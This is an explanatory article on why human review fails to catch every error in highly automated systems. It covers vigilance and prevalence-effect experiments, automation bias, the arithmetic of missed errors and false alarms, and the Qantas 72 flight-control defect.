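# Why human checking does not eliminate errors in highly automated systems

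## What human checks are expected to do, and the arithmetic of missed errors

Automation means giving a machine or program work that people used to do, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, sorting good parts from bad on a production line, reading a scan or writing code. Organisations that automate such work usually keep someone nearby to notice when the machine goes wrong. This is usually called *human oversight*, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour.

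Oversight exists because testing is never complete. A *residual defect* is a fault in design, software or output that remains after all planned tests and reviews. Some residual defects are *silent*, meaning they trigger no alarm and pass every available test. A *check* is any step, by a person or a machine, meant to find an error before it does harm. Human checks often remove a large share of the errors that reach them, though the share depends partly on what the person has to do.

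### Three jobs

One job of a human checker is to watch the machine while it runs. An operator in a control room, for example, follows the displays and steps in if the process drifts. Another is to review the machine's output, such as a diagnosis or a change to a program, and accept or reject it before anyone uses it. A third is to be a *fallback operator*, who takes over when the automation fails, like a pilot with the autopilot engaged or the test driver in a driverless car. The same person often does two of these jobs at once.

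Policy writers usually classify human oversight by where the person stands relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person in the loop as approving each decision, a person on the loop as monitoring and intervening in exceptions, and a person over the loop as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Only people in or on the loop have a chance of stopping an individual error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observes that generative AI, which writes text and code, has moved many people from supervising a process to judging finished work. It also warns that involvement does not prove oversight, since someone can keep approving an AI's actions while paying only superficial attention.

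### How a check goes wrong

A check can miss a real error, or it can raise a *false alarm* by flagging a correct item. Its *miss rate* is the share of real errors it lets through. Psychologists describe the tradeoff between misses and false alarms with signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell bad items from good ones) from their *criterion* (how much evidence they want before calling an item bad). A reviewer who starts to demand more evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

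People miss a larger share of errors the longer they watch and the rarer the errors are. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection of rare signals as time spent watching grows. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace a long dispute over whether people become less sensitive to signals, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them, or stop looking. The *prevalence effect* is the rise in the miss rate when the target is rare. Its cause is more settled, and according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, it is mainly a shift in the criterion. On a leading account, people who seldom find a target want more evidence before they say "present", and they have a separate threshold for how long to search an item before giving up, which can also cause misses.

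The vigilance decrement applies most directly to watching, and the prevalence effect to reviewing. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, links it to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so "complacency" need not mean laziness. *Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm.

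### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that oversight has a built-in problem. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

She begins with designers, who may see human operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She concedes that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Operators are left with the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. They must also check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

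Taking over requires skills that fade without use, a problem that also arises when doctors use AI for diagnosis. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must step in quickly doesn't have that time. Takeovers also tend to call for unusual actions, because something has usually already gone wrong. The operator therefore needs more skill than average, even though automation has given them less practice.

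Bainbridge argues that monitoring is harder than it sounds, and cites laboratory work for the claim that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do that part of the job, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

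Bainbridge's last argument, which is about logic more than attention, is that the human monitor has "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account. A person therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is applying its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners automated because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the monitor has no sound basis for judging that either.

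Outside the control room, a reviewer with an afternoon, the source documents and a test that the answer must pass can often verify work that they could not have produced. Calling the checker's task "impossible" is too strong there, because the argument assumes that the checker has little time and only their own judgement to go by. Bainbridge also concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her half-hour limit on sustained attention has exceptions too, since Klein and Feltmate report that interruptions and feedback can reduce or even remove the vigilance decrement.

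She recommends that the system shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Operators should spend part of each shift in manual control or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. She advises against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, since operators would stop trusting it. She concludes that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

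Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that people's variability keeps most systems working, because people constantly fill the gap between work as designers imagined it and work as it happens. A count of missed errors leaves out that contribution, so it does not justify removing the operator.

### Counting the errors that remain

With that limitation in mind, the count itself is simple:

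errors left = items × machine error rate × miss rate

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the same product as *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* is the probability that an output contains an error, and *d* is the probability that review detects the error.

In an example with invented numbers, a machine processes a million items and makes an error once in every 1,000. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Engineers then reduce the error rate to one in 10,000, but the reviewers, who now encounter errors less often, catch only 50% of them.

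| | Original machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors the machine makes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 800 | 50 |
| Errors left | 200 | 50 |

The number of errors that get past review falls from 200 to 50, a fourfold improvement. Someone who assumed the reviewers would perform as before would have expected a tenfold one, to 20 errors.

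The organisation may not notice the shortfall because, as Naito points out, institutions observe only the errors they detect. In the example, detected errors fall from 800 to 50, a sixteenfold drop, so a manager who tracks them would think the system had improved four times as much as it has. Higher volume can also cancel the gain. If the owner responds to the better machine by running four million items instead of one million, and nothing else changes, 200 errors get through again.

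Why should the catch rate fall at all? The prevalence effect and complacency are two reasons, and the next section takes up the detection rates that experimenters have measured. There is also a reason that involves no lapse of attention. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who knows the machine's error rate and checks only for as long as checking pays. Suppose it takes *κ* minutes on average to find a defect that is there, *R* minutes to repair it, and *c* minutes to deal with the consequences if it slips through. If the chance of finding the defect rises with checking time along an exponential curve, there is a break-even error rate:

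*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

If finding a defect takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600, *q*† is about 0.85%. A machine that errs less often than that is not worth checking, so all its errors go through. If the machine errs more often, the worker checks just long enough to bring the share of defective items down to *q*†. The miss rate therefore rises in inverse proportion to the machine's error rate. In this range, a better machine makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of errors that remain.

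The model's result for the illustrative case is bleaker than the table's. Reviewers who rationally let through 20% of errors at a rate of one in 1,000 have a break-even point of one in 5,000. Once the machine errs only once in 10,000, they should stop checking, and all 100 errors remain, half as many as before. The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, and Lijo finds that with other curves the share of escaping defects drifts. Lijo also tested the model with AI reviewers, not people. But for anyone who pays for checking by the hour, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that rarer errors justify less checking. *When better AI makes oversight harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches a similar conclusion from the employer's side. They find that the rarer the errors, the more an organisation has to pay to keep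 people looking for them.

### What false alarms do to the reviewer

Suppose that reviewers, besides missing some errors, also wrongly flag 1% of correct items. With the original machine, this adds 9,990 false flags to the 800 correct ones, so about one flag in 13 marks an actual error. With the improved machine, there are 9,999 false flags and 50 correct ones, so only about one flag in 200 marks an actual error.

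Following up those flags at ten minutes each takes a little over two hours for every real error with the original machine and more than 33 hours with the improved one. An investigator who closed every flag from the improved machine unread would be right 99.5% of the time and would rarely see any sign of a mistake. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how frequent false alarms can lower operators' trust in an alarm system, slow their reactions and make them less inclined to respond at all, which is known as the "cry wolf" phenomenon. If investigators looked into only half of the flags, chosen at random, they would miss half of the errors the improved machine had flagged. Its effective catch rate would drop from 50% to 25%, and 75 errors would remain.

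Most people find the one-in-200 figure surprising because a 1% false alarm rate sounds small. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this point about detecting computer network break-ins in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. The proportions can be much worse than in the example. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates that a test with a 1% false alarm rate would produce 139,000 false alarms a year, compared with an expected 3.7 true positives.

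Holding the false-alarm rate at 1% for both machines is a simplification because, as Caruso and colleagues note, false alarms typically fall when targets become rare. If the rate fell to 0.1%, about one flag in 21 would be real, which would be much easier for reviewers to tolerate. But reviewers lower the rate by demanding more evidence before they object, which also makes them miss more errors.

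### Adding a second check

An obvious way to catch errors that one check misses is to add another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the first reviewer doesn't change the chance that the second will miss the same error, both will miss 4% (20% of 20%), so 40 of the original machine's 1,000 errors will survive instead of 200. *Dependence between checks* is the tendency of a second check to miss what the first one missed. If the second reviewer misses everything the first missed, all 200 errors still survive. With partial dependence, the number is between 40 and 200, and the formula for it is given later, in the discussion of factory inspectors.

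Independent checks are hard to arrange. Some errors are difficult for everybody to see, and two reviewers who work from the same misleading document are likely to draw the same wrong conclusion. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the item may also check it less carefully. The same problem arises when one of the checkers is a machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who combine their own information with an AI's recommendation, and includes "correlation neglect", the mistake of counting overlapping evidence as if it were separate. For example, a doctor may feel surer when a program agrees, even though both relied on the same blurred scan.

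## Experiments on people watching a reliable machine

During the Second World War, British airmen over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were extensively trained and clearly motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

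### Watching for a rare signal

Mackworth published his main result in 1948, in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank white clock face. The pointer moved one step every second but occasionally jumped two, and participants had to report each double jump. According to *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022), there were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one in every 100 movements.

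Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, then 26%, 27% and 28% in the next three, so nearly all of the decline came early. Mackworth tried several ways of preventing it. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. People who had to listen for a telephone call did worse overall but improved sharply when the call came, an hour in, with a message urging them to try harder. Mackworth gave another group a second display showing an aircraft and told them to expect more signals when it supposedly entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. As Shalev points out, a better understanding of a watch's purpose does not improve people's performance.

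*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals done after Mackworth's and found an average loss of about 10 percentage points. Half of the loss came within 15 minutes and almost all of it within 35. Some studies found much larger losses, especially when people had to follow a moving object with their eyes, but about as many found smaller ones.

Teichner sharply criticized the evidence because most participants had had little practice and few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. He therefore used the best score from the first half-hour as each study's starting point. Using the best score would produce some apparent decline by chance alone, so the true average decline may be less than 10 points.

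A loss of that size matters when a single miss is a disaster, but the watcher still catches most signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people missed signals throughout several hours of monitoring 6 to 36 sources at once, even though their performance hardly declined.

### Watching a machine while doing other work

Mackworth's participants only had to watch, and no machine helped them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied a task closer to a pilot's job. Its 40 participants ran a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the first of two experiments, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

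For some participants, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose routine had constant reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose routine varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The second experiment removed the steering and fuel tasks. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant.

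The usual explanation is that the tasks compete for attention. Bad steering shows immediately, whereas neglecting a gauge usually has no consequences because the machine monitors it too. If the machine's reliability stays the same for 20 minutes, people can settle into checking the gauge too rarely. If its reliability keeps changing, they have to keep checking. Without competing tasks, they have no reason to look away. Constant reliability led to poor detection even when the automated routine missed almost half of the malfunctions, so people can stop watching a machine because it is predictable, even if they don't think it works well.

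In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested whether people monitored an automated task poorly only because they were looking at the wrong part of the screen. They moved the task to the centre of the display, and people still monitored it poorly.

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". Someone who divides their time perfectly among several instruments will still be looking at the wrong one when some failures occur. A low detection rate therefore doesn't show that an operator was complacent. An experimenter would have to show that the operator looked at the instrument less often than its record justified. This is a good reason not to blame operators, but it doesn't make their checking more effective, because a missed failure does the same damage whether the operator was careless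 or was sensibly attending to something else.

A more practical worry is that no airline would accept automation that missed one malfunction in eight. *Near-perfect automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) used a much more reliable system. Its 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two errors, a missed target and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants noticed the missed target, while 67% noticed the false alarm, perhaps because a false alarm puts something on the screen to disagree with. People who failed to notice the errors came to trust the automation more, as one would expect if they judged it by the errors they had seen.

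### Following the machine when it is wrong

In *Automation bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The automation loaded instructions from air traffic control and carried them out, but a few times it did one of these steps wrongly. The displays showed each mistake, but no alarm sounded. The pilots missed roughly half of these failures.

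Later in the flight, a message warned of an engine fire while the engine's other indications stayed normal. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet pilots had told the experimenters that such a message would not be enough on its own to establish a fire. About two-thirds of them also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

Shutting down an engine may be a reasonable precaution when a second one is running and the alternative is to ignore a fire. The false memories are harder to explain as caution, and suggest that the message changed what the pilots thought they had seen. If so, asking them afterwards whether they had checked the other instruments would not have revealed the problem.

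The pilot study had no comparison group flying without automation, but a companion experiment with students did. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students an automated aid that reported events and recommended responses. They told the students that the gauges were always right and the aid only usually right. The aid sometimes failed to report an event that the gauges showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those events, and students with it to 59%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

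The aid raised the miss rate on events it failed to report from 3% to 41%. These figures cover only those events, so they don't show whether an aid that fails rarely enough would reduce students' errors overall.

### Attention as a common cause

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention plays a central part both when people miss an event that the machine did not report and when they follow a wrong instruction from it. A reliable machine reduces the attention people give to its gauges, and a recommendation can likewise reduce the attention they give to contrary evidence. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects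 teams.

Experiments with a simulated process plant support part of this account. For *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey recorded which data 24 participants opened before accepting an automated diagnosis. They often checked less than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more, though still not always enough. Training can therefore reduce the problem, although the 2010 review concluded that training cannot prevent it.

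Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that some people followed wrong advice even after opening all the information that contradicted it. They may have looked at the information without taking it in, which fits the attention account well, or noticed the conflict and discounted it, which is closer to misplaced trust. A record of which screens a person opened does not show which happened, so an organisation cannot prove that a check took place by showing that the reviewer opened the file.

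### Looking for things that are seldom there

A different difficulty for reviewers who examine one item after another is that most items are fine. Klein and Feltmate describe an early test by Baddeley and Colquhoun in 1969. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The experimenters varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, participants found more of them and raised more false alarms.

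An experiment in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) made the effect famous. Volunteers looked for a tool among other overlapping objects on a cluttered background, a rough imitation of a baggage X-ray. The last column of the table applies the volunteers' miss rates to 10,000 images.

| Share of images with a tool | Miss rate | Tools missed in 10,000 images |
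|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 |

When tools became 50 times rarer, the miss rate rose about fourfold, and the number of missed tools fell about twelvefold. If searchers had kept their original miss rate, they would have missed only 7 tools at the lowest prevalence instead of 30.

The main cause is a shift in the searchers' criterion. An example with invented numbers shows how large its effect can be.

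Suppose a reviewer scores each item by how suspicious it looks. Good items score 0 on average and faulty items score 3, and the scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, 3 standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity (written *d′*). The reviewer flags every item that scores above some threshold. The table shows the results for 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty.

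| Threshold | Faulty items missed | Good items flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| 2.5 | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| 3.0 | 50 | 13 | 63 |

Moving the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 raises the miss rate from 7% to 31%, about the same change that Wolfe and colleagues measured, even though the reviewer can tell good items from bad exactly as well as before. The higher threshold prevents 600 false alarms but causes 24 more misses. The reviewer is therefore right to raise it if a missed fault does less than about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm.

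A reviewer who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would go further, to about 3, and miss half of the faults. Telling that reviewer to be more careful is therefore poor advice, because they already believe they are being careful. An employer who wants fewer misses has to make clear that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and then accept the extra false alarms.

### Are the misses real?

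Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff thought many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. Someone who has pressed the "absent" key a hundred times in a row may press it again just as they notice a target. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let people correct their previous answer. People caught many of their own mistakes, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might not be a general cause of high miss rates.

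Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe answered them in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). They gave people the same chance to correct themselves in a harder search through simulated baggage, and people still missed rare targets much more often than common ones. Both results can be right. People usually see the target when they look at a simple display, so most errors are slips. They often give up too soon on a cluttered display or decide that a doubtful shape is harmless, and a second chance to press the key doesn't help if they never recognised the target. An "undo" button is still worth having because it is easy to add.

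The other common doubt is whether these findings apply to professionals, since students in a laboratory have little practice and nothing to lose. Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on experienced readers. However, they measured accuracy by the area under a curve that combines all possible thresholds. That measure captures sensitivity but, by design, would not show a shift in the criterion.

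In *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too. The second session was an experiment, so nobody's treatment depended on it, though one might expect lower stakes to make radiologists miss more cancers rather than fewer.

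The same group tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who were better at finding threats in simulated bags when threats were common. So the prevalence effect occurs in trained people too. The size of the effect in any particular job is less certain, because the miss rate depends on how hard the items are to find as well as how rare they are.

### Planting known errors

If people miss targets because they are rare, an employer can add artificial ones. Airports do this with a system called *threat image projection*. Software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and after the screener responds, it displays a message that the threat was artificial. The screener sees more threats and gets feedback, and the airport can measure how many the screener finds, which would be hard to do with real bombs because they are so rare.

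Bainbridge expected people to lose trust in a computer if it failed more often. Planted errors largely avoid this because the message tells the screener that someone put the threat there on purpose, which gives the screener no reason to trust the machine less.

Early research on vigilance supported the idea. Experimenters using clock tests in the 1950s and 1960s found that adding artificial signals reduced the decline over time if they resembled the real ones, but not if they looked very different. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, however common the signals were in the later test.

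In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several remedies for the prevalence effect. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed. People did adopt one after a short burst of searches in which targets were common and they learned after each search whether they had been right. They kept it for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

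*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013) tested the same remedy. The screeners first worked through three blocks of bags in which at most 5% contained a threat, with no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained a threat and the screeners got full feedback. The fifth block returned to the low rate. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fifth block than in the first three, and they were more willing to call a bag a threat. Since the fifth block always came last, some of the gain could come from practice. The fifth block also came immediately after the fourth, so the study cannot show whether the benefit would last through a week of bags without threats.

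Planting errors in short bursts gives reviewers experience of frequent errors with less ongoing work than planting them constantly. Suppose 10,000 items contain 10 real errors. Planting 91 more would raise the prevalence to 1%, the level at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets. Raising it to 50% would take 9,980 planted errors and almost double the reviewers' work.

When planting errors works, it does so mainly by lowering the reviewers' threshold, which also produces more false alarms. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 2.5 back to 1.5 would catch 24 more faulty items and flag 600 more good ones. Opening more bags at an airport may be worth it to find a bomb, but the extra false alarms would be harder to justify for a minor fault on a production line. Whoever plants errors must also remove every one that the reviewers miss, or the check will add defects.

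The more serious limit is that people can only plant errors they have already thought of. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff, who had earlier doubted the prevalence effect, and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. Players were very poor at finding the rarest kinds of prohibited item, even though prohibited items in general were common. A screener who sees planted guns every day may therefore get better at finding guns but remain bad at finding an unfamiliar bomb. An employer who judged that screener by the planted guns would not see the problem.

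## Flight-control software: defects that passed every test (Qantas 72 and the 2025 Airbus recall)

Software testers face a similar limit, because they mostly test for failures they can foresee. On 7 October 2008, flight-control software that had been in service for about 15 years put a Qantas airliner into a sudden dive over the Indian Ocean. The fullest account is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigated for just over three years.

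### The 1.2-second rule

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth. On an A330, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can also act on their own to prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. If this angle, called the *angle of attack*, gets too large, they push the nose down.

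Three data units supply the angle of attack. For most measurements, the software took the middle of the three values, which limited the effect of one faulty unit. This method was less reliable for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both can give similar errors when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. Airbus therefore averaged the values from units 1 and 2, whose sensors are on opposite sides.

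To protect this average, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds if unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle value. If the unit stayed wrong for more than one second, they stopped using it for the rest of the flight. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on a remembered value during a manoeuvre, so the computers had to take a fresh reading after that time. They accepted it without comparing it with the other units' readings.

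At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, and marking them as valid. The computers filtered out almost all of them. Two minutes later came a pair with exactly the wrong spacing. Airbus later reproduced the dive in simulation with this sequence:

1. A first spike triggered the rule, and the computers held the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computers kept using unit 1.
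3. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, unit 1 was in the middle of a second spike and reported 50.6 degrees. Unit 2 correctly reported 2.3.
4. The computers averaged the two, got about 26 degrees, and moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, 10 degrees in the nose-down direction.

Another safeguard prolonged the command to just under two seconds. The software normally limited how fast the angle could change, so the false value faded gradually after the spike ended.

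The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but the computers blocked the input (Flight Safety Australia, *Beast in the machine*, 2025). The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

Having three flight-control computers did not prevent a second dive. After the first dive, an internal check removed the computer in charge from elevator control, but its eventual replacement used the same rule and data and commanded a gentler dive less than three minutes after the first.

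### How the flaw got past the checks

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. It had started with the A320's rule, which had no 1.2-second memory. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight-control design, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus responded by redesigning the rule and adding the memory.

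The redesigned rule then went through more safety assessment, simulation and testing. Airbus had a ground rig with the aircraft's systems installed and running, and test aircraft that recorded more than 10,000 flight-control measurements. The safety assessment for the whole flight-control system was over 2,000 pages long. It listed the outcome that occurred on flight 72, a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew", but the only cause it identified was two data units going wrong at the same time. Airbus had considered spikes from one unit and concluded that the rule could handle any single failure.

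These checks looked at the software in different ways, but they depended on the same knowledge of how a data unit could fail. The unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes in its failure analysis, and Airbus had seen very few spikes on any one flight. The testers therefore had no reason to simulate two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the defect by working through every type of input in each mode of operation, especially when the software switched modes. That would be a huge task for a whole flight-control system, but a reasonable one for a small change to a critical rule. European officials told the investigators that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at such a change.

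There was one more chance to find the problem in September 2006, when the same data unit on the same aircraft produced false warnings for half an hour. The flight-control software filtered the bad data so well that the flight path was unaffected and the fault looked harmless. The crew switched the unit off, and maintenance staff realigned it, tested it and found nothing wrong. The ATSB considered it reasonable that nobody investigated further, since single faults in duplicated equipment are fairly common.

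### What the pilots could do

The pilots were fallback operators with about two minutes' notice and almost no useful information. They could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the air-data part of unit 1. They were getting stall and overspeed warnings and a stream of caution messages. One message reported a fault in a different part of unit 1, but none contained an instruction to switch off the air-data part or any indication that the flight controls were at risk. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them, or most other crews, to find the right switch in time.

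The crew's skill mattered more afterwards. The captain corrected both dives without overreacting. A stronger reaction could have caused more injuries. He then flew by hand, using instruments that did not depend on unit 1. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

On 27 December 2008, a data unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way. By then, Airbus had sent airlines a procedure specifying which switch to use when a particular message appeared, and the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds. There is no reason to think they were more alert than the first crew.

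This was a temporary measure, and Airbus had to revise the procedure twice in its first three months. The permanent repair was new software, which according to the ATSB (2011) dropped the 1.2-second memory and added a check for oscillating readings. All of Qantas's A330s had the new software by November 2009.

Seat belts also protect people in a sudden dive, even if nobody has found the defect that causes it. On Qantas 72, about 7% of the people known to be wearing one needed hospital treatment, compared with 32% of those seated without one and 52% of those out of their seats.

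### Why the flaw met the certification limit

The European rules under which Airbus certified the A330 set a maximum rate for each kind of failure according to how much harm it could do. A "hazardous" effect, such as serious injury to a small proportion of the people on board, could occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours. A "catastrophic" effect, such as the loss of the aircraft, had to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

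The ATSB classed the dive as hazardous. It was already close to the most severe dive that the flaw could cause, and the software would not have commanded one like it near the ground. A330s and A340s had flown just over 28 million hours, with one such event:

1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 in 100 million per hour

The limit would have allowed nearly three such accidents in the same number of hours, so an aircraft can meet its safety requirements and still contain a defect that injures more than a hundred people.

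However, a single event is weak evidence about a rate. If one event occurs in *T* hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/*T*, which here is 1.7 in 10 million per hour. The record is therefore consistent with the requirement but too short to rule out a true rate above the limit.

Airbus had also set itself a stricter target for this type of dive, one in a billion, and calculated that the design met it. But the calculations covered only the simultaneous failure of two data units, so they left out the actual cause of the dive.

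Regulators did not ask for a failure rate for the software itself. In 1988 guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepted that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. It pointed manufacturers to a standard for developing software in an orderly way, with the strictest procedures for the most critical programs. Airbus had to follow the strictest level for its flight-control software. Regulators can also certify an aircraft on the assumption that pilots will contain a failure, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

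### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

*e*^(−*λT*)

To find the 95% upper bound after a perfect test, one looks for the failure rate that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

A run of 3,000 hours without a failure can rule out a failure rate above one per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. Testing for the lower rates that matter in aviation takes much longer.

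| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The entire A330 and A340 fleet flew 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, slightly fewer than the first row requires. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car would have to drive to prove its safety.

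Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also concluded that running several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs does not help, because engineers would first have to show that the versions fail independently, which would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

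*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, someone with no other information should give it only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A perfect 1,000-hour test therefore justifies roughly 50% confidence in the next 1,000 hours and very little in the next million.

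Even these results are optimistic, because they apply only if the test conditions match those in service and the software stays the same. A million hours of testing with healthy data units would not show how the software handles spikes 1.2 seconds apart. After an update, the earlier hours count only to the extent that engineers can show the change did not affect the behaviour in question.

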